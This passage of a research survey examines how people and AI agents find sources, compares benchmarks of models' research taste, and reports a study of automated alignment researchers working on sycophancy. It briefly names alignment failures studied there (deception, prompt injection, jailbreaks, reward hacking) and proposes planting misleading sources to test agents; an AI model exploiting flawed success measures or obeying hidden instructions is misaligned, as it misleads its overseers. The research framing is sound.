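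An experimenter could still adapt all three designs to the sycophancy brief. They could make one of the agent's search tools start returning papers from an unrelated field, then see whether the agent switches tools and whether a larger budget delays the switch. They could swap the venues and citation counts of two papers on retraining. They could also plant a blog post that falsely claims a popular sycophancy test has no faulty questions, and leave the test's question file, which contains nine, where the agent can find it. The experimenter can see whether the agent opens that file before relying on the test, even if nobody knows the best way to reduce sycophancy.

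## How people and assistants find sources in practice

The classic non-experimental study of how people find sources is Greenhalgh and Peacock's 2005 audit, *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*.

### Where one review team found its sources

Greenhalgh and Peacock were part of a team that reviewed how new ways of organising services spread through healthcare. The subject spanned 13 research traditions, so the team began by browsing in libraries and bookshops to get a feel for it. They scanned over 6,000 abstracts and book titles, selected 1,004 papers and books for closer study, and cited 495 in their report.

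Greenhalgh and Peacock then traced how the team had found each of the 495 sources. Planned searches of databases and journals supplied 30%, following references and citations supplied 51%, and the researchers' own knowledge, contacts and luck supplied 24%. The shares add up to 105%, presumably because the team found some sources by more than one method.

Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance on terminology, application, and reporting of citation searching*, split the 51% into 44% from reference lists and 7% from looking up later papers that cited a known one. Greenhalgh and Peacock timed some of the methods:

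| Method | Share of the 495 sources | Time spent | Time per useful source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching 15 databases | About 25% | Two weeks | 40 minutes |
| Going through 32 journals by hand | 5% | One month | 9 hours |
| Following reference lists | 44% | Not recorded separately | – |
| Looking up later citing papers | 7% | One day | 15 minutes |
| Own knowledge and emails to colleagues | 23% | Little | – |

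Looking up citing papers yielded about four useful sources an hour, compared with 1.5 for searching the databases. It also turned up five systematic reviews, three of which no other method found. But the team couldn't have started with this method, because it requires a known paper. These rates are also averages, and under foraging theory, a searcher should decide when to move on based on the current rate. After a day, few useful sources may have been left among the citing papers.

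The team found five sources by chance. One was a major systematic review, which someone who didn't know about the project handed to a team member in a coffee queue.

In reviews of medical treatments, by contrast, a single database of trials held 79% of the studies, and searching 26 databases beyond the main four added only 2.4%, according to earlier figures cited by Greenhalgh and Peacock. A drug reviewer can say at the outset what makes a study relevant, while the healthcare team had to work that out as it read. Keyword search seems to work best when the searcher knows the relevance criteria in advance.

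A more recent audit got different results from the 2005 one. Hirt and colleagues reviewed studies of citation searching and found 52% of them through databases, 28% through reference lists and 12% through citing papers. Their topic was narrower and easier to name in a query, and databases had improved since 2005, but two audits aren't enough to tell which of these mattered. *Supplementary search methods were more effective and offered better value* (Cooper, Lovell and Husk, 2018) reports a public health case with results closer to those from 2005.

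Such audits are rare partly because review teams seldom publish the details of their searches. *Use of a search summary table to improve systematic review search methods* (Bethel, Rogers and Abbott, 2021) provides a standard table for recording them.

### What a keyword test leaves out

The healthcare team found about a quarter of its sources by keyword search, so a test that gives an agent only a keyword search box covers only that part of the team's method. It doesn't measure how well the agent decides which items in a reference list are worth pursuing, a judgment the team made for every paper it read in full. The test could therefore miss that an agent is good at choosing references if it is poor at writing queries.

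Following citations isn't enough by itself either. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production* reports that, in a simulation, this method had better precision than standard searches but poor recall, and did worse in social policy than in environmental management. A fair test would therefore offer both citation searching and standard searches, and record which one the agent used to find each paper.

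Human practice is not always a good model. *Conduct and reporting of citation searching in Cochrane systematic reviews* found that reviewers checked reference lists in 87% of a sample of medical reviews from the Cochrane organisation, but looked up citing papers in only 9%. Looking up citing papers was the fastest method that Greenhalgh and Peacock timed.

Personal contacts are harder to include in a test. In *Supplementary search methods versus bibliographic database searching to identify studies*, Cooper, Gonçalves-Bradley and colleagues (2025) suggest that contacts can work well on complex subjects because telling an expert what you are looking for, and why, may be quicker than writing queries for several databases. The expert can also name a paper that the searcher didn't know how to describe. It is still unclear how much such methods add overall, and Cooper and colleagues have planned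 a review to find out.

### What researchers ask for

The Allen Institute for AI has published logs from two of its Asta tools: Paper Finder, which returns a ranked list, and ScholarQA, which writes a report with citations. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and other actions from February to August 2025. A language model labelled 30,000 of the queries by purpose, and a query could have several labels:

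| Purpose | Paper Finder | ScholarQA |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a broad topic | 65.0% | 51.6% |
| Explaining a concept | 23.5% | 28.2% |
| Causes and relationships | 12.0% | 19.1% |
| Finding support for a claim | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Finding gaps in research | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Finding datasets, software or other tools | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Solving a problem or proposing ideas | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Many queries were as brief as "GLP-1 and diabetes", and fewer than half included any conditions for the sources. The most common condition was about the research method (42% of queries), while 11% specified a certain quality or type of publication and 5% included a date limit.

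A broad query and an open brief both leave the assistant to decide what is relevant, but someone who types "GLP-1 and diabetes" may only want an overview. Requests to solve a problem are closer to an open brief. They were rare, perhaps because researchers had little reason to bring such problems to a paper finder.

People changed their requests with practice. Broad exploration fell from 61% of first queries to 53% of queries after a user's tenth, and requests for evidence to support a claim rose from 6% to 10%.

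### When chat assistants search

Researchers also use general chat assistants, which must first decide whether to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The 613 participants, recruited online, used their rights under European data law to request their chat histories and then donated them. The histories included web search queries, results and citations where the company supplied them.

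In a separate experiment, Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT histories to a recent model from each company. The last row gives the share for which each model searched:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 310 | 102 | 100 | 101 |
| Replies that involved a web search | 6.1% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Average queries per request, when searching | 3.1 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
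| Average results per request, when searching | 43 | 17 | 41 | 14 |
| Share of results cited in the answer | 13% | 20% | 2% | 34% |
| Share of the 1,000 test messages searched | 14% | 83% | 77% | 58% |

Claude searched least often in people's own conversations and most often in the experiment. Many differences between the two settings could explain this. Users of each assistant ask different things, the conversation histories include older models, and a model may receive different instructions on a company's website than through its programming interface. The test messages were also unusual because half of them had originally led ChatGPT to search.

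Amani and colleagues tested whether instructions change how often a model searches by swapping them between OpenAI models. The o4-mini model ran searches in response to 634 of the 1,000 messages under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat did so for 140 messages under its own instructions and 169 under those of o4-mini. The instructions had an effect, but the choice of model had a larger one.

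To see whether searching helped, the researchers had each model answer the same messages again with search turned off. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. With search, average factual accuracy rose from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek. For Claude it fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. This is weak evidence that search made Claude less accurate, because in a check of 30 answers the rating model came within one point of the typical human rating only 67% of the time.

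Answers scored higher still when the models didn't search, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need to. That may be right, but those messages may also have been easier to answer. The researchers would have had to make the models search for those messages too to find out whether searching would have improved the answers.

### From request to query

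When an assistant searches, its query is usually shorter than the user's message. Nearly 80% of users' messages had more than 20 words, while almost all the assistants' queries had fewer than about 15. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once. Claude sent one at a time, so it could read each set of results before writing the next query.

Amani and colleagues traced about 80% of the words in assistants' first queries to the earlier conversation and about 30% to the latest message, with some words appearing in both. Assistants therefore start largely with the user's vocabulary. Their later queries drew more on what they had found and added names, dates and places.

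Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, looked at the same process on a much larger scale. They analysed 14.4 million requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open-source search service, from June to December 2025. A language model compared each query with the one before it:

| Change from the previous query | Share of steps | Overlap between the two sets of results |
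|---|---|---|
| Moved to another side of the topic | 37% | 7% |
| Repeated it with little or no change | 32% | 78% |
| Narrowed it | 22% | 23% |
| Broadened it | 9% | 23% |

In fact-finding sessions, near-repeats grew to 43% of steps by the ninth step. They were less common in sessions that required reasoning, at 18% overall. Agents changed the number of results they requested in only 1.35% of sessions.

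Across all steps, an average of 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in earlier results. This resembles Bates's berrypicking, in which each find can change the next question. But the agent may not have taken those words from the results, and the log doesn't record what it read.

It is also unclear whose searches these were. The requests came from only 558 network addresses, an average of about 7,000 sessions each, so much of the traffic was probably automated experiments rather than questions from individual users. Ning and colleagues compared a sample of the queries with four well-known benchmarks and found that less than 0.4% resembled them, but the agents could have been running other tests.

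### What people open and what assistants cite

Asta's users followed a link to at least one paper in only about 15% of Paper Finder's lists and about 5% of ScholarQA's reports. In Paper Finder, the odds of a click were 39% lower for requests for available data than for otherwise similar requests, and 18% lower for requests with a date limit.

Haddad and colleagues treat a click as a sign of success because people who clicked were more likely to come back. Yet clicks on Paper Finder's links fell by 24% between a user's first and fourth queries. They attribute the drop to users getting enough from the summaries in the list. If so, a list that gets no clicks may be useless, or it may be so informative that nobody needed to open anything. In ScholarQA, clicks to check the evidence behind a claim rose by 27% over the same period.

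Haddad and colleagues report how often people opened papers but not what kinds they chose. Their released data record which papers Paper Finder showed, in what order, and which ones users clicked, so another researcher could check whether people prefer famous papers or open whatever comes first.

Citations are the closest equivalent to clicks for chat assistants, and they are also an incomplete record. In users' conversations, Grok retrieved about 41 pages per answer on average and cited less than one. Depending on the system and setting, 14% to 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported by a page that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. The assistant may have used the page without crediting it, or may have already known the fact. Either way, judging source choice from citations alone could miss much of what shaped the answer.

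The search engine behind each assistant also limits which sources it can choose, so comparing two assistants partly means comparing their search engines. Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site, was prominent only in DeepSeek's.

### Comparing the records with the tests

The near-repeats in Ning and colleagues' logs fit the stopping experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues saw agents keep querying a source they had judged useless. The researchers in those experiments knew the source was useless, but an agent in the logs may have been either stuck or checking an answer.

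Agents rarely broaden their searches, which is also consistent with Ding and colleagues' finding that useful papers are lost mostly because they never appear in the search results. An agent that keeps narrowing its first idea will rarely find papers that use different terms. But we can't confirm from the logs that any useful paper was missed.

The agreement is looser on authority. Assistants tended to cite websites that were more popular than the average site in their results, much as models in the metadata experiment favoured prestigious papers. But the popular sites may simply have had better pages.

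Real use differs from the benchmarks mostly in scale and precision. A typical Asta session had one or two queries and lasted four minutes in Paper Finder or eight in ScholarQA. Benchmark tasks often require finding every paper that meets a detailed list of conditions. Even the benchmark that took queries from Paper Finder's logs was weighted towards those the system had handled badly, so it doesn't represent ordinary requests. Testing rare, difficult searches can still be worthwhile, since a research project may depend on them.

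The people in these records also chose to take part. Asta's users agreed to share their data, and people with confidential projects or embarrassing questions may be less willing to do so. A larger sample would still underrepresent them if they kept refusing.

Nor does any of the records include an answer key. Greenhalgh and Peacock could trace every source their team cited, but not a paper that all its methods had missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't see, and their capture-recapture method offers a partial remedy. Suppose two assistants search independently on the same brief, and a researcher judges which of their papers are useful. The first finds 40, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second assistant found half of the first one's papers, so it probably found about half of all the useful papers, which puts the total at

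40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the assistants found 50 papers, so about ten are missing. This estimate depends on the searches being independent, but they aren't if both assistants start with the user's words and favour the same popular sources. Their lists would then overlap more than independent searches would, and the researcher would underestimate how many papers both had missed.

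## Whether good source choice goes with research taste

A quick test of source choice can stand in for slower tests of research taste only if agents that choose papers well also choose good problems, ideas and experiments.

Zhong and colleagues measured both the reading and the ideas of the same agents. Their benchmark, IdeaTaste, covers machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models (models that predict how an environment will change). In each area, they limited agents to literature available by the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals from it. They then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers released between January and August 2026. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total. Each agent had 20 steps to plan, search and draft, and could cite only papers it had retrieved.

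### How IdeaTaste scores reading and ideas

The first step in calculating the citation score is to compare one proposal with one later paper. Their overlap is the number of sources both cite divided by the number at least one cites. If the proposal cites papers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the later paper cites *a*, *b*, *e* and *f*, they share two of six sources, so their overlap is 1/3.

For a whole set of proposals, Zhong and colleagues take two averages. One is the average overlap between each proposal and its closest human paper, and the other is the average overlap between each human paper and its closest proposal. Suppose the agents write a second proposal that cites *a*, *b*, *c* and *g*, and a second human paper cites only *h*, *i* and *j*. Both proposals overlap the first paper by 1/3, so the first average is 1/3. Nothing overlaps the second paper, so the other average is 1/6. The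 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × 1/3 × 1/6 / (1/3 + 1/6) = 0.22

Agents that keep returning to one corner of the literature therefore lose points, even if each proposal resembles some human paper.

To score ideas, a language model reduces every abstract to five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compares each human paper with the five most similar proposals and identifies which parts match. Rare matches count for more. If a share *p* of human papers match another human paper on some part, that part has a weight of −log₂ *p*. Among papers on machine learning systems, 28% match another on the problem and 4% on the approach, so the weights are 1.8 and 4.6.

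Zhong and colleagues also scored the human papers against one another and used the results as the human level. On average, the agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because human authors could read work released during 2026 and the agents could not. One team may also publish two papers with nearly the same reference list, which would raise the human level without reflecting better judgment.

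### More context and more proposals

The agents started with different information. Some had only the definition of their area, and some also had a topic. Others had a map of the area's most common tasks and methods, and a fourth group had a topic and access to other agents' proposals.

This information mostly changed how widely the agents read. When given a topic, four of the six models cited papers up to three times as diverse as those the human authors cited. But the proposals were only slightly closer to what human researchers went on to do. The map of the area helped least, and gave the lowest citation score in 19 of 24 comparisons.

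Writing more proposals didn't close the gap either. Zhong and colleagues went from 300 proposals per area to as many as there were human papers, an increase of 4 to 17 times. Both scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

The agents often found the right problem but proposed a different solution. For example, some language models use only a few of their parts, called experts, for each word. A device with little memory has to keep fetching these experts from slow storage. The human paper retrained the component that chooses experts so that it would reuse recent ones. Qwen3.8-27B proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts it would need, so that the device could fetch them early. The judge counted a match on the problem and motivation but not on the approach or research plan.

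### Did the better readers have better ideas?

At first sight, IdeaTaste suggests that better source choice goes with worse research taste, because models with higher citation scores tended to have lower idea scores. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, had the lowest citation score and the highest idea score.

A review by human experts gives reason to be cautious about this result. Eleven people with experience reviewing papers rated 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which was which, and each document received two reviews. Llama's proposals matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest ratings.

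The table compares the reviewers' overall ratings with the models' citation scores, averaged over all areas and kinds of context. Both are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Author | Citation score | Reviewers' overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.6 | 22.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.9 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.0 | 35.6 |
| K2 Horizon | 5.1 | 42.5 |
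| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.2 | 44.4 |
| Human researchers | 18.6 | 49.5 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.9 across the six models, but it falls to about 0.3 without Llama. Each rating also comes from only 16 proposals. We can conclude at most that one weak model did badly at both choosing sources and proposing research, not that the two abilities generally go together.

Reviewers rated the proposals nearly as highly as the human papers for presentation (58 against 63) but much lower for expected success (50 against 71). Part of the gap in expected success may arise because reviewers saw each document's abstract. A finished paper's abstract often reports that the method worked, while a proposal has no results to report. The blinding was also imperfect, since reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, although they also said this of 39% of the human papers.

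Half of the proposals in the review matched no human paper. The gap in expected success was 26 points for these and 15 points for proposals with a match. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. That is plausible on average, but a few of them could still be excellent. One reviewer scored an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku at 75 out of 100 and mistook it for a human paper.

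Zhong and colleagues warn that their IdeaTaste scores measure how well agents anticipate a community's choices, not scientific merit. A paper counts even if it is weak, because it records a direction that somebody chose. Like INSPIRE, IdeaTaste can therefore favour agents that make conventional choices.

### Judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment directly, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals to measure how often models prefer the same proposal as experienced researchers do. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Random guessing would give 50%, and other researchers would agree on an estimated 77%.

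To build the test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, which ten safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could enter the test only if one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

This selection was necessary because the researchers' first judgments agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The 77% figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases, and experts would agree less often about a typical pair. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the test partly measures agreement with that person.

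Models made at least one avoidable mistake. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and models judged how well it answered the question even though the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting. More reasoning did not reliably help the other models.

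### Designing experiments

A proposal that experts like may still fail, so another approach is to score a model's choices by their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote and ran the code, so the model's programming skill had little effect on its score.

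Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent. Every attempt had up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. For each task, the best expert attempt served as the standard. The measure of taste is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

Both times are for reaching the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

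Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one task, so its result covers the other seven. Opus 5, which led INSPIRE, scored 1.29, but its interval runs from 0.69 to 2.33, so it may have been better or worse than the experts.

These tasks come with a chosen problem and a clear score, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though the drops were not statistically significant. The models also succeeded mostly by combining and adjusting known methods. A model that checked 540 of their final submissions against the literature found no entirely new components. The experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't distinguish the models from people.

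The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reviewing the literature before they started, and the models could search the web. In one variation, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 think for longer between experiments. It then searched the literature much more widely and used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently. But the interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may be due to chance. Opus 5 also began to predict results and set rules for abandoning experiments, so wider reading is only one possible cause.

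### Choosing between directions

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Taste-Bench, a benchmark of 502 two-choice questions built from records of agents at work. About a fifth of the questions concern machine learning research, and the rest concern software engineering.

Each question comes from a point where an agent could have gone in two directions. Sometimes two attempts at the same task split there, one succeeding and the other failing. Other times, a single agent took a wrong turn and later corrected it. The tested model sees everything up to that point and chooses a direction.

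Models answer each question twice, once with the options in each order, and must be right both times. Guessing would therefore score 25%, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. That is further above chance than Fable 5's 60% on TASTE, where guessing scores 50%.

Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was 62% when a decisive fact was already visible and 21% when the answer became clear only after considerable further work. More reasoning made almost no difference for the two models that the researchers tested at several settings. Some of these questions may have been impossible to answer at the time. Human reviewers who saw the outcomes almost always agreed with the official answer, but this doesn't show that they could have predicted it.

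In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked models what a project should do next. They drew on 19 machine learning papers to make 80 pairs, each matching a direction the paper's authors recommended with a plausible one from a similar paper. One project had trained agents to search biomedical papers. Its authors recommended giving the agents tools for following citations and judging the reliability of sources. The alternative was to let experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

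Eight models chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45% to 67.5% of pairs, and the alternative in both orders for 15% to 36%. On the remaining pairs, their choice depended on the order. Always picking the option worded most like the project description would have matched the authors' choice 80% of the time, so a higher score would not necessarily show better taste. In a small pilot with ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, 61% of choices matched the authors'.

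Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choice as correct. When they reworded the prompts, most of the models' stable disagreements with the authors remained, which suggests that these were real preferences rather than slips. Authors may also recommend work they had no time to finish, and a good outsider could reasonably prefer something else.

*TastyBench* uses citations instead of opinions. Models rank finished papers, and their score depends on how quickly those papers gathered citations. Trehan and Chopra object to such measures because citations reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories more than the quality of their work.

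### Comparing the rankings

If good source choice goes with research taste, models that do well on INSPIRE should also do well on TASTE and TasteVal. Ten models took at least two of the three tests. The table gives two scores for TASTE, one from the main version, in which models predicted what a particular researcher would prefer, and one from a version in which they gave their own opinion.

| Model | INSPIRE (nDCG@10) | TASTE, predicting a researcher | TASTE, own opinion | TasteVal (compute multiplier) |
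|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.284 | 51% | 62% | 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.189 | 52% | 46% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.164 | 48% | 47% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.151 | 56% | 52% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.110 | 41% | 45% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 55% | 55% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 49% | 47% | 0.50 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 59% | 60% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 45% | 50% | 0.40 |
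| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 54% | 46% | 0.12 |

Opus 5 chose papers best on INSPIRE but did no better than chance on the main version of TASTE. When it gave its own opinion, however, it agreed with the researchers on 62% of pairs, the highest score in that column. It may therefore be worse at imitating a stranger than at judging research.

Even that difference could be due to chance. For a model that guesses on 92 pairs, the standard error is

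√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 0.052

This is about five percentage points, and the usual 95% interval extends twice that far in each direction. The interval is about 41% to 61% for Opus 5, which scored 51%, and about 50% to 70% for Fable 5, which scored 60%. The real uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Baig and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about which models are better.

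The scores of the 19 models that took TASTE have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, and we would expect about 5.2 if every model had guessed at random. Their order on TASTE therefore carries very little information, though this doesn't prove that they were all guessing. A test this noisy would show almost no correlation with INSPIRE even if reading and taste were closely related.

A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. For the five models that took both INSPIRE and TASTE, it is 0.3 with the main prompt and 0.6 with the prompt that asks for the models' own opinions. For the seven that took both TASTE and TasteVal, it is 0.1 with the main prompt and 0.6 with the opinion prompt. The higher correlations are weak evidence of a link, but five or seven models are too few to rule out chance, and the results depend too much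 on the choice of prompt.

INSPIRE and TasteVal have only two models in common, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5 did better on both. GPT-5.6 Sol led Taste-Bench but came third on INSPIRE and scored 48% on TASTE.

### One ability or several?

The tests also involve different tasks. On INSPIRE, an agent tries to recover the papers behind one team's solution. On TASTE, a model compares proposals that another AI has written. On TasteVal, a model can learn from its own experiments, while on Taste-Bench it makes a single decision and can't gather more information. A person could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others, and many excellent experimenters depend on a colleague to suggest the problem.

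Taste seems uneven even within a single test. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance before trusting an improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this, yet its overall compute multiplier was 1.72. On IdeaTaste, agents matched human researchers on problems far more often than on approaches. Human papers also match one another less often on approaches, but even after allowing for that, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further short on approaches than on problems.

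Still, low correlations between noisy tests can't show that the abilities are separate. To find out, researchers would have to give several dozen models the same tests, each long enough that a model gets nearly the same score on a retake. If taste is mainly one ability, models that do well on one test should do well on most of the others. If it is several, scores should correlate mainly within groups of tests, perhaps with choosing papers and problems in one group and designing experiments in another.

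### What could explain a link

If a link does exist, one explanation is that reading well improves ideas. An agent that finds the right paper learns about a method it would not have considered, or finds out that someone has already tried its plan. The discussions behind TASTE give this some support, since in 9% of the disagreements one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Different expectations about what would work in practice caused more of the disagreements (23%), although past reading may have shaped those expectations too.

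IdeaTaste offers less encouraging evidence. Agents with an assigned topic read more widely, but their ideas did not come much closer to human ones. However, the experiment changed how widely the agents read, not necessarily how good their sources were. Ajith and colleagues gave GPT-5 better sources, the central references of a real paper, but its predictions of what the paper did were still only moderately close.

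Taste could also guide reading, because an agent with a good hunch searches for the right papers. IdeaTaste can't rule this out, because it told agents to form a hypothesis early and then test it with searches. The sources they cited therefore depended partly on the ideas they already had.

General capability might instead explain both. A model that reasons better and knows more should be better at choosing papers and at designing experiments, even if neither skill helps the other. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier closely follows a general index of model capability. Taste-Bench scores correlate less strongly with a standard programming test, at 0.63, so general ability explains at most part of the differences in those scores. On IdeaTaste, the oldest model matched the most human ideas, which general capability would not predict.

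These explanations can all be true at once, but experiments could measure how much each contributes. To test whether reading improves ideas, an experimenter could give some copies of an agent a good reading list and others a poor one, then have reviewers rate their proposals blind. The copies have equal capability and don't choose their own sources, so neither general capability nor taste in reading could explain a difference in ratings.

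The reverse experiment would give some copies of the assistant a promising mechanism and others a plausible but unhelpful one, then let them search freely. If the first group found better papers, this would show that starting with a good idea helps the assistant find better papers.

General capability is harder to hold fixed when comparing different models, but a partial correlation gives an estimate. Let *r* be the correlation between reading and taste, and let *a* and *b* be their correlations with general capability. The link that remains after allowing for capability is

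(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Suppose *r* is 0.6, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.7. The remaining link is 0.04/0.43, or about 0.09, so capability would account for almost all of a correlation that looked strong. If *a* and *b* were both 0.3, the remaining link would be 0.56.

Instead of comparing different models, an experimenter could compare versions of the same model before and after training. Ding and colleagues roughly doubled one model's INSPIRE score by training it on example searches, and an experimenter could test both versions on Taste-Bench. Pan and colleagues trained a model to make better choices between directions, and it also completed more programming tasks that it hadn't seen. The versions from before and after that training could be tested on INSPIRE. Either experiment would need a third copy of the model with the same amount of training on something unrelated, because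 any extra training might make a model slightly better at everything.

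## Source choice in automated alignment research

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether reading helps AARs by taking the reading away, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents that worked on the sycophancy brief were part of this study, which also covered nine other alignment failures, including deception, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help).

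### From the survey to an experiment

Each run began with a literature survey. Four librarian agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched the web and wrote an entry for each useful method they found. Each entry explained the idea behind the method and when it should help, then gave the steps and settings another agent would need to reproduce it. Each librarian covered a different area, so if one overlooked a paper, the others were unlikely to find it.

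Five AARs, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one repeated four steps:

1. It read the survey and a scoreboard of every method tried so far, ran a fresh web search and ranked a few candidate methods.
2. It wrote a short paper on its first choice, citing at least five earlier works, before it had any results.
3. It trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
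4. A separate program scored the model, and the AAR posted the result and its code to a forum that all five could read.

The AARs could also add to the survey at any time, as one did with the entry on catastrophic forgetting.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves. If the untrained model scores s₀ on a benchmark and the trained model scores s, the share of headroom closed is

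c = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each. A method that closes 60%, 40% and 10% on three benchmarks gets the cube root of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 29%. If it leaves any benchmark no better than before, it gets zero. The scoring program also enforced the rule against damaging general abilities by testing mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following.

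In Chen and colleagues' results, the best methods closed between 26% of the headroom, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AARs had never seen. Experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the AARs took an average of 6.4 hours to outscore the best human proposal on each. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AARs usually had 150 or more attempts.

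### Taking the survey away

To find out which parts of the setup mattered, Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with some of them missing. The table gives the best score after 150 methods:

| What the agents had | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, survey and internet | 23.3% |
| Survey and internet, but no forum | 17.1% |
| Forum and survey, but no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

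The fairest test of the survey compares the last two rows, because neither team had internet access. Without the survey, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the forum lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the internet did no detectable harm as long as the agents had a survey the librarians prepared beforehand.

The team with a survey and no internet beat the team with everything by about six points, a gap as large as the apparent drop from losing the forum. Few people would conclude from this that web access makes a researcher worse. Each row is a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a condition, the results varied by more than the gaps between the rows, so they call the ordering suggestive.

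Settling the matter would take many more runs. If the results of identical runs had a standard deviation of nine points, an experimenter would need about 16 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of nine points. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an AAR at roughly $4 an hour in model use. At that price, 32 full-length runs with five agents each would cost about $31,000, plus the cost of chips for training.

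Even a confirmed gap would only show that a survey is better than none. Nobody varied which papers went into the survey, so we can't tell how much the choice of papers mattered. The teams might have benefited just from having recipes ready to use, whichever methods the librarians had picked. To isolate the effect of source choice, an experimenter would have to give the teams surveys of the same length and format that covered different papers.

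Claude Opus 4.8 had presumably learned about many of the same methods in training, which may be why the team without a survey still closed 20.7% of the headroom.

A separate experiment hints at which of the two earlier hunches about sycophancy, faulty training data or a suppressed right answer, pointed to the more useful papers. Chen and colleagues limited some teams to supervised fine-tuning, or training the model on example answers. These teams could choose or build their data but could not change the training objective. Their best methods closed 4.5% of the headroom with data they made themselves and 6.0% with public data. Another team, which could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a "teacher" version of itself, reached 18.7%. Without these limits, the AARs reached 26.4%, using a teacher whose internal activity they had pushed away from sycophancy.

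A reading list based only on the data hunch would therefore probably have left out the most useful methods for this model. The evidence is indirect because the experiment restricted what the agents could do, not what they could read, and each restriction had only one run.

### Following the dominant literature

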